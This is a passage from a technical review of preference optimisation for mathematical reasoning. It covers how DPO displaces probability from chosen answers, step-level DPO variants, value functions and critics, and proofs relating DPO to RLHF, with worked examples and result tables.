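A mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, but a policy can reach it through many differently worded solutions. If the policy samples one solution, its chance of being right is the total probability of all the solutions that reach that answer. Accuracy stays the same if a correct solution loses probability to a rewording of itself, and falls if the probability goes to solutions with a different final answer. Studies of displacement usually measure the probability of only the solutions in the training data, so their results don't distinguish these two cases.

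### How lowering a wrong answer can lower a right one

Each DPO update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, but both pushes change the same parameters. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the combined effect. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. For a small step on one pair, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability is proportional to

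$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term comes from raising the chosen answer's probability and is never negative. The second is a side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the chosen answer's probability rises. If they point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer, the chosen answer's probability can fall. For example, if the chosen answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, the expression is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

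Correct and wrong solutions to a problem often share most of their text. DPO pushes up the probability of each token in the correct solution and pushes down the probability of each token in the wrong one. These pushes cancel on a shared opening but not after an error, because the text before each token then differs. If a wrong solution omits a minus sign and then solves the resulting equation correctly, DPO pushes down the probability of the valid steps after the mistake. The model represents those steps much like the matching steps in the correct solution, so some of the reduction carries over to the correct solution. It can also carry over to the shared opening, even though the direct pushes there cancel.

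Razin and colleagues developed a score that predicts which pairs will cause this. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that a model computes from the text so far before turning them into next-token probabilities. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient expression with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training on separate sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. Chosen answers became more probable in the low-scoring sets and much less probable in the high-scoring ones, and the order of the sets matched the prediction for every model.

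*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) suggested a simpler predictor, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other. In Razin and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, this edit distance did not predict the falls in probability. However, the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different models and seldom differ by only one line, so the test is weak evidence about pairs of nearly identical mathematics solutions.

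### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues also trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. This rules out explanations that depend on long answers or on conflicts between training examples. The figures below are averages over ten runs, each measured when the preferred word's probability had fallen furthest.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
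|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |

The largest fall in probability for Llama was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing. The damage came from training on preferred and rejected words with similar meanings. The update favours words whose vectors align with the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors. Subtracting the vectors of near-synonyms cancels much of their shared meaning, and the remainder may favour a word with the opposite meaning.

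Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way the probability of a correct answer can fall, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy gives the most likely next token a probability of 0.80, the correct token 0.15 and a wrong token 0.05. Training against the wrong token lowers its logit and raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The correct token would lose about 40% of its probability even though its logit rose.

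The effect depends on how likely the wrong token was. If the wrong token started at 0.80 and the third token at 0.05, the same step would raise the correct token from 0.15 to 0.20. A policy's own mistakes are usually fairly likely under that policy, but mistakes written by someone else may not be, so there is reason to expect better results from training on the policy's own answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops this argument further.

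The example leaves out DPO's upward push. An equal push on the correct token at the same point would raise its probability from 0.15 to 0.33. In long solutions, most of the upward and downward pushes act at different points, after the two texts have diverged, so they need not balance this way. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, rewordings of both, and unrelated text. Under DPO, all of these became less likely. But a sequence made of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answer became more likely, and its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a policy this concentrated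 on its top-ranked tokens is more likely to repeat phrases.

The squeezing effect might explain why Code Llama wrote meaningless code after offline DPO on other people's programs, but too high a learning rate could also have caused this.

### Measurements on mathematics

Unlike the experiments above, those in *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics. The paper attributes DPO's weaknesses to three properties: the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected answers instead of improving chosen ones, and probability spreads to answers outside the dataset.

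Their theoretical argument compares the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\frac{\partial L / \partial \pi_l}{\partial L / \partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen answer is a thousand times as likely as the rejected one, the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is a thousand times as large as the derivative for the chosen answer. This ratio overstates the imbalance because training does not adjust probabilities directly, and the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are equal and opposite. In an appendix to the same paper, the gradients for individual tokens are also of similar size. The ratio therefore does not explain why chosen answers lose probability. An explanation has to include the overlap between answers or the squeezing effect.

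Yan and colleagues illustrated the three properties with a small network that chose among ten possible responses to four prompts. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses outside the dataset. But they trained the network for 2,000 epochs, and they note that DPO on real language models typically runs for one.

The mathematics experiment used Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters, trained on pairs of solutions to MATH problems. The chosen solutions came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset itself, and the rejected ones came from either that same model or a Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to 2,000 test problems.

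| Model | Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | Change in chosen log-probability per token | Change in rejected log-probability per token | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | No training | No training | – | – | 12.2 |
| 13 billion | Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 14.4 |
| 13 billion | Dataset | Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 9.2 |
| 13 billion | Baichuan | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 12.8 |
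| 13 billion | Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 9.3 |
| 33 billion | No training | No training | – | – | 36.5 |
| 33 billion | Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.003 | −0.004 | 37.5 |
| 33 billion | Dataset | Baichuan | +0.158 | −0.073 | 36.6 |
| 33 billion | Baichuan | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 37.3 |
| 33 billion | Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 38.1 |

Chosen solutions became less likely only when Baichuan had written both solutions in each pair. For the smaller model, this setting also gave the best accuracy. A fall of 0.05 in log-probability per token would make a particular 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely, yet accuracy rose by 2.2 points. When the chosen solutions came from the dataset, their probability rose and accuracy fell by about 3 points. The probability of specific training solutions therefore did not reliably predict how often the model solved new problems.

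Yan and colleagues put more weight on the rejected solutions, whose probability fell least when Baichuan had written both the preferred and rejected solutions. But across the other settings, a smaller fall did not reliably go with higher accuracy. The four 33-billion-parameter runs all finished within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy.

The same paper attributes PPO's advantage over DPO largely to avoiding the three properties. Its direct comparison of the two methods used Chinese poems and advertising slogans, not mathematics, and PPO did better on six of the seven measures. PPO scored 0.82 against DPO's 0.75 for following a poem's required tone pattern.

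### Repairs to the loss

One common fix adds a likelihood term, which keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer after the push from the DPO loss has faded. Its effect in the iterative DPO studies varied from model to model. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B. The model's score rose from 22.0% to 24.6% on AIME24, a small test, but fell from 19.3% to 18.9% on AIME25 and stayed at 66.5% on AMC23.

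Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the worked example, the chosen solution's log-probability fell by 2. With a penalty coefficient of 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.0. This cancels the whole margin and returns the loss to 0.693, so lowering both probabilities in this way does not reduce it.

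*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a similar idea. Its loss strengthens the pull towards the reference model for each chosen answer that loses probability. In the paper's experiments with ordinary DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three.

Yan and colleagues instead set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, to slow the fall in the probability of rejected answers. This raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH from 37.5% to 38.0%. The sampling error with 2,000 test problems is about one point, so the gain may be noise.

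Lin and Han made a larger change. They argue that relative ranking is "unsuitable for reasoning", because a solution is right or wrong and being better than another one is not enough. They replaced the DPO loss with one that classifies each answer separately:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the worked example, where the implicit rewards are −0.2 for the correct solution and −1.2 for the wrong one, DPO gives both solutions a weight of 0.27. The binary loss pushes the probability of the correct solution up with a weight of 0.55 and that of the wrong one down with a weight of 0.23. This helps counteract the fall in the correct solution's probability, but the probability can still fall.

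To compare the losses, Lin and Han collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few changes as possible. This gave about 4,000 pairs in which the two solutions shared most of their text. They tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, on positions from the board game Connect Four and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

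| Training | Mathematics average | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Binary loss | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| Binary loss with a moving threshold | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO barely changed the mathematics average, while the binary losses raised it by about 5 points on the same pairs. This is good evidence that the choice of loss can matter. It does not show that relative ranking is the problem, because the binary loss with the best mathematics score also comes close to ranking the answers. Its threshold follows the average implicit reward of all the answers. If every pair looked like the worked example, the threshold would be −0.7, both answers would get a weight of 0.38, and the loss would depend only on the margin, as it does in DPO.

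Oh and colleagues got large gains in mathematics from tuned offline DPO, which also conflicts with the claim that ranking does not suit reasoning. Their model wrote each solution separately, so the two solutions in a pair probably overlapped less than in Lin and Han's edited pairs.

Other fixes change the training data. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's replies to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The test covered only conversation.

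### Whether displacement explains the gap

Some researchers argue that chosen answers are bound to lose probability, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts their argument. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers, those answers are typical of its output, and their average log-probability should fall as the policy moves away from the reference model.

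This makes some displacement unsurprising, but correct answers need not become less likely. In the earlier example of a policy that improves from 20% to 65% accuracy, the log-probability of giving a correct answer rises by 1.18 and that of giving a wrong one falls by 0.82. The average change over the reference model's answers must be negative, and here it is −0.42.

Displacement can also occur when a model is trained on its own answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers it had generated before training. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented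 it, but raised refusals less. Studies of reasoning usually pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, which should make this kind of failure less common.

GRPO, which trains on newly sampled answers, shows a milder form of the same effect. For each mathematics problem in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the probability of the correct solutions, and then reset the model. On some problems the correct solutions gained very little probability or became less likely. The wrong solutions to these problems were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that use search tools, and adds that wrong answers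 with low probability make the effect worse.

When Deng and colleagues stopped GRPO from lowering the probability of wrong solutions, the probability of correct ones generally rose much more than with ordinary GRPO. But the average performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 1.3% lower. Lowering the probability of wrong answers therefore has benefits that the probability of the correct training solutions does not reflect. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise suggests that lowering the probability of wrong answers may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

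In the online DPO experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, chosen answers lost little probability. This fits the squeezing account, since the policy was correcting mistakes it was likely to make at the time. It also makes it hard to tell whether displacement or stale answers explain weak offline results, because fresh answers may remove both.

The evidence suggests that displacement contributes to some failures of offline DPO but is not a general cause of the gap. In the Baichuan experiment, accuracy improved even though the chosen answers became less probable. Accuracy can also fall when chosen answers become more probable.

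Changing the loss can still close part of the gap between DPO and GRPO without fresh answers. Lin and Han also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 4,000 problems from the same collection. Across AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, the average was 34.6% for DPO, 42.3% for the binary loss with a moving threshold and 47.5% for GRPO. The binary loss closed about 60% of the gap, although these tests contain only about 100 problems in total and the offline methods had help from Gemini's corrections that GRPO did not. Displacement in the strict sense may not have held DPO back in this experiment, because late in training its wrong solutions were losing probability rapidly, while its correct ones had mostly just stopped gaining.

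## Experiments that give DPO feedback on individual steps

One explanation for DPO's weaker results on reasoning is that it has no critic to identify which step of a long solution went wrong. If so, feedback that locates the mistakes should improve DPO's results, and other methods without a critic should also do badly on long solutions.

Suppose a policy starts a problem with a 0.6 chance of solving it. The chance is still 0.6 after each of the first two steps but falls to 0.1 after the third, and the final answer is wrong. An accurate critic would predict these values, and the drop of 0.5 would identify the third step as the faulty one. If the same solution is the rejected answer in a DPO pair, the update lowers the probability of all three steps.

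In a real example from *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), a problem states that $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and asks for $g(4)$. The solver needs the value of $x$ for which $f(x)$ is 4, but in its second step the model set out to find $f(x)$ when $x$ is 4. That step lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.6, and no later step changed it. Across a sample of MATH problems, most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, so a signal spread evenly over a solution falls mostly on such steps.

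### Ways of finding the faulty step

Step-level versions of DPO use the same loss as DPO or a similar one, but change what the preference pairs compare. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists tree search, models that score individual steps, and stronger language models as sources of the labels.

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs of single steps. They collected the model's wrong solutions, and GPT-4 or a person found the first wrong step in each. The model then wrote new continuations from the last correct step. The first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen step, and the original wrong step became the rejected one. The loss applies only to these two steps, and the problem and the earlier correct steps serve as the prompt.

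In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) created wrong solutions by keeping the steps of a correct one up to a random point and having the model continue from there until it reached a wrong answer. The mistake therefore comes after that point, but the method doesn't show exactly where. To make errors more likely, they raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They did this gradually, from 1.1 to at most 1.4, because a sudden increase could produce garbled text.

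Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that DPO loses something useful for reasoning by discarding the value model. Their method, SVPO, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and scores each step by the average result of the attempts that pass through it. When two possible next steps have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen step. SVPO also restores a value model by adding one output layer to the policy. An extra loss term pulls the implicit reward margin between two steps towards the difference between their predicted values.

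*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combined pairs of whole solutions with two kinds of finer comparison. For the first, the model wrote several continuations from each point in a wrong solution. A step counted as unreliable if a larger share of continuations failed after it than before it. For the second, GPT-4 found and corrected the first arithmetic error.

The table gives accuracy on MATH as a percentage.

| Method | Model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-level method | Gain over plain DPO |
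|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 0.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 1.6 |
| SVPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 2.4 |
| MDPO | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 1.9 |

Step-Controlled DPO also beat plain DPO on three fine-tuned Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model trained with Step-Controlled DPO reached 88.5% on GSM8K and 58.1% on MATH.

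The gains are consistent but small. A single score on the 5,000 MATH test problems has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the smallest gain could be noise. Plain DPO barely improved any of these models, whereas Oh and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base by more than 12 points on Math500 with tuned offline DPO. That model had not been through the same fine-tuning, so it may have had more room to improve. Even so, some of the DPO baselines that the step-level methods beat were weak, and the advantage over a well-tuned baseline could be smaller.

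### What changed besides the step labels

Step-Controlled DPO applies its loss only to the text after the branching point. Ordinary DPO on the two full solutions would give exactly the same loss and gradient, because the terms for their shared opening cancel. Any advantage over plain DPO must therefore come from the choice of pairs.

In Step-DPO, who wrote the chosen steps mattered about as much as the step labels. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% on MATH before training, 55.1% after training on chosen steps written by GPT-4, and 55.8% after training on chosen steps it wrote itself. Lai and colleagues point out that GPT-4's corrections are much less probable under the model being trained, which makes them harder to learn from. The 0.7-point difference is small, but it is consistent with the evidence that DPO works better on a model's own answers.

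Lai and colleagues also applied Step-DPO to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model already trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without a critic. Its MATH score rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. Step labels may therefore improve on GRPO alone, although the new maths problems used in the training may also have contributed to the gain.

MDPO changed the loss as well as the data, using the loss from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Training Qwen2-7B-Instruct with this loss on whole solutions, without step labels, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 81.7% to 82.5%, nearly half of the eventual gain. Adding pairs built from unreliable steps raised it to 83.2%, and adding corrected calculations raised it to 83.4%.

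The corrected calculations helped more on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with harder numbers. Training on them alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, while Step-DPO reached 42.9%. But Lin had also added training problems made by replacing the original numbers with more complex ones, so the model was trained on problems much like those in the test.

SVPO comes closest to separating the step labels from the value model. Chen and colleagues removed the loss term that connects the value model's predictions to the policy and trained again:

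| Training of DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the connecting term | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| Full SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

On MATH, half of SVPO's gain over plain DPO remained without the connecting term. This suggests that step labels and the value model each contributed about 1.2 points, but it doesn't fully separate their effects. The value model shares almost all of its weights with the policy, so training it may change the policy even without the connecting term. The value model also learns from the numerical search scores, while a preference pair records only which of two steps scored higher, so some of the value model's contribution may come from this extra detail.

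The value model helped much more at test time. Chen and colleagues used it to choose between several candidate next steps, which raised the MATH score from 59.5% to 64.4%. Keeping three partial solutions at a time raised the score to 67.2%. A value model can therefore be useful for search even if it improves training only modestly.

### Offline training with a learned value function

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, kept the training data fixed but restored a value network. Their method, OREO, uses the same token-level theory that relates DPO's log ratios to changes in value. At every point $t$ in an answer, the best policy $\pi^*$ and its value function $V^*$ satisfy

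$$V^*(s_t) = R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $R$ is the reward at the end, $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_i$ is the token chosen at point $i$. DPO uses this equation only at the start of the answer. OREO trains a policy and a value network together to satisfy the equation at every point, by reducing the squared difference between its two sides.

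Suppose the value network learns the values in the worked example. $\beta$ times a step's log ratio should equal the change in value, so this product should be 0 for the first two steps, leaving their probabilities unchanged, and −0.5 for the third. DPO doesn't set such targets for individual steps.

OREO beat DPO, KTO (a related method for unpaired answers), and supervised training on correct solutions on both GSM8K and MATH. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with OREO reached 52.5% on MATH using only the original training problems. Using the value network to guide search at test time improved MATH accuracy by up to 17.9% in relative terms.

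This is better evidence for the value function itself than the gains from Step-DPO, because OREO's value network learns from whether each solution was right or wrong and needs no labels for individual steps. But OREO's advantage over DPO may come partly from other differences. OREO does not need pairs, so it can also use problems whose recorded solutions are all right or all wrong, which DPO has to skip. It also replaces DPO's ranking loss with a squared error and adds a separate KL penalty.

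Other researchers have since returned to value functions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, places OREO in a wider trend that includes A\*-PO. A\*-PO estimates the value of the best policy before training, then needs only one new answer per prompt during training.

### Why GRPO can work without a critic

A policy can learn to reason even when every token in an answer gets the same training signal. GRPO, like DPO, has no critic and treats all tokens in an answer alike, yet DeepSeek used it to train R1, one of the best-known reasoning models of 2025. Online DPO matched GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues.

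This is because many answers together can reveal what a single answer cannot. Suppose the policy in the worked example writes 80 solutions that share the same first two steps. Thirty continue with the faulty third step, and three of these still reach the right answer. The other 50 continue with a sound third step, and 45 of these are right. In total, 48 of the 80 (60%) are correct. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6.

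| Part of the solution | Solutions that contain it | Correct | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two steps | 80 | 48 | 0 |
| Faulty third step | 30 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Sound third step | 50 | 45 | +0.3 |

On average, GRPO applies no push to the first two steps and pushes against the faulty third step by 0.5, as an accurate critic would. The critic can identify the fault from one solution, whereas GRPO needs enough solutions for the pushes on harmless steps to cancel.

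DPO can benefit from the same averaging. The faulty step appears in 27 of the 32 wrong solutions and in only 3 of the 48 correct ones, so across many random pairs it will usually be in the rejected solution.

Real solutions rarely share exact wording, so the averaging depends on the model treating similar steps alike. It also needs enough examples of each mistake, which an offline dataset may lack. Step labels could therefore matter more for offline DPO than for GRPO or online DPO, but none of the experiments above tested this directly.

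GRPO has limits on hard problems, and a critic would not necessarily remove them. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 38.4% when trained on the three easier levels and 36.6% when trained on all five. They attribute the lower score to the limited capacity of small models. If a policy almost never solves a problem, its chance of success is close to zero after every step, so even an accurate critic would give every step nearly the same value.

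### How well PPO's critic ranks steps

The credit assignment explanation also depends on PPO's critic judging partial solutions well. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath on GSM8K and MATH. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and counting how often it succeeded.

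The critics explained 70 to 90% of the variance in the values, which is usually a sign that they are well trained. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic picked the best one at a rate close to chance for most of training on MATH. Its predictions also became less accurate further into a solution. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied steps that followed.

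These two results are compatible. Much of the variation in value probably comes from some problems being easier than others. A critic can be good at predicting which problems are easier and still be unable to compare two ways of continuing the same solution. Such a critic is still useful to PPO as a baseline, but DPO does not need a baseline.

The best PPO settings in this study also made little use of the critic to compare neighbouring steps. After searching over settings, the researchers used the simplest form of advantage, the final reward minus the critic's prediction. In the worked example, the reward is 0 and the prediction before each of the three steps is 0.6, so all three would get an advantage of −0.6, and even with a perfect critic, this one solution would not be enough to single out the third step.

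VinePPO, the researchers' alternative, removes the critic and estimates values by sampling. At each step, the current policy writes nine continuations, and the share that succeed is the estimated value. The step's advantage is the change in this value, which would be close to 0, 0 and −0.5 in the worked example. The sampled values were within 0.05 of the true ones 70 to 90% of the time, while the critic's accuracy started much lower and rose to about 65%. The sampled values were also far more reliable than the critic for picking the best of five next steps.

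VinePPO did better than PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive on both datasets with both models, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. The extra sampling made each update take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and five times as long for the smaller one. But on MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and one-third for the smaller one. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

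Better step values can therefore improve reinforcement learning, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of more accurate values, because VinePPO also calculates the advantage from them differently. A change in value also does not always indicate a reasoning error. In one solution, the correct step $\frac{4+3c}{7}+\frac{14}{7}$ received an advantage of −0.3, and the routine step after it received +0.4. With nine continuations, the standard error of a value near 0.5 is about 0.17, so changes of this size can be partly noise.

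### What "critic-free" means

The term "critic-free", which developers apply to DPO and GRPO, doesn't specify where the training labels come from. Step-DPO has no critic, but GPT-4 or a person judges its partial solutions. SVPO and MDPO get similar judgements from repeated attempts from the same point. The version of Step-DPO that *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses as a baseline takes its labels from a step-scoring model trained using at least eight sampled completions per step.

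*GPO* (2025) proves that if pairs rank alternative steps by their advantage, step-level DPO has the same optimal policy as a reinforcement learning objective that weights each step's log-probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the advantage under the reference model. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged has a weight of 1, while the faulty step in the worked example has a weight of 0.007. Whoever labels the pairs must first estimate the advantages, which a critic would otherwise do.

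A gain from step labels is therefore weak evidence that DPO suffers from lacking PPO's critic. The critic is trained only on the rewards of finished answers and, at least in the VinePPO experiments, learns little about which step is better. GPT-4's labels add knowledge from a stronger model, and sampled continuations add many more checks against the correct answer. Lai and colleagues gave DPO and Step-DPO the same number of examples, but the Step-DPO examples contained more information.

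The missing critic is therefore unlikely to be the main reason offline DPO trails reinforcement learning on mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues did not measure critics on code, however, so the missing critic could still matter in programming, where PPO's lead over DPO was largest. OREO leaves open the possibility that a value function helps when the data are fixed. Testing that would require training DPO and OREO on the same paired solutions, with no extra problems for OREO and no step labels for either.

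## Proofs of when DPO and RLHF agree and when they part

Proofs compare the policies that DPO and RLHF would reach if training found the exact optimum. They can therefore separate a flaw in DPO's objective from poor settings or unlucky data, which experiments cannot easily do. Under some conditions, the two policies are the same. They can differ when the data leave out some answers or when a model is too limited to represent what it is trained to learn.

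### When both methods reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and judges prefer A in three comparisons out of four. The reward model fits these data best when $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ is 0.75, which puts A's score 1.10 above B's. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy for those scores makes A three times as likely as B, so it chooses A 75% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy directly until the implicit rewards differ by 1.10, and the resulting policy also chooses A 75% of the time.

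The general proof has two steps. First, both methods fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same pairs, so they learn the same reward function if they optimise over the same set of reward functions. Second, the reinforcement learning stage searches for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the best policy for that reward. DPO's policy is already the best one, so reinforcement learning cannot improve on it.

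The result depends on four assumptions:

- Both methods use the same preference pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them.
- Every reward function that the reward model can represent corresponds to a policy, and every policy corresponds to such a reward function.
- Each stage of training finds its exact optimum.
- If there is a reference model, the policy class contains the policy that would minimise the loss if any policy at all were allowed.

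A simpler version of the theorem replaces the reference model with a reward for high entropy and does not need the last assumption. Shi and colleagues also avoid that assumption by matching the reward model to DPO's log ratios rather than to plain log-probabilities. They find that, with this change and unlimited data, the two methods do equally well even if neither model can represent the truth.

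The theorem holds even if the data are scarce, do not cover every answer, or come from judges who do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. It guarantees only that the two methods agree, so both may reach the same bad policy.

The equivalence also makes the usual advantage of online training harder to explain. A learned reward model contains no information about the judges beyond what was in the preference pairs, and scoring new answers with it cannot add any. A correctness check does add information, because each time PPO or GRPO generates a new solution to a mathematics problem, the check gives the policy a right-or-wrong label that no fixed dataset contained. The equivalence does not cover comparisons in which only one method gets these labels, as in many of the reasoning experiments.

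### Answers missing from the data

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions that RLHF cannot produce. Their example has three possible answers and a dataset of one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One solution for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
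| The solution for RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss in this example is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls to zero when $y_2$ has no probability, and it does not depend on $y_3$. DPO can therefore move 90% of its probability to $y_3$, an answer that no judge has seen. Zeng and colleagues note that the 90% is arbitrary, since other splits between $y_1$ and $y_3$ give the same loss. RLHF cannot choose $y_3$, because the reference model gives it zero probability, which would make the KL penalty for using it infinite.

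The proof depends on $y_3$ having zero probability under the reference policy, but real language models give every answer some probability. If the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, RLHF could fail in the same way. The single pair gives no information about the reward for $y_3$, so a reward model might happen to score it 1 point above $y_1$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy for those scores would multiply the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by about 22,000 and choose $y_3$ 99.8% of the time.

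More generally, suppose the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability and the reward model can represent any reward function. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss is then also the best policy for its own implicit reward, and no other reward fits the data better. RLHF could have learned the same reward and reached the same policy, so DPO has no extra solutions. This agrees with the finding by Swamy and colleagues that the equivalence holds regardless of data coverage.

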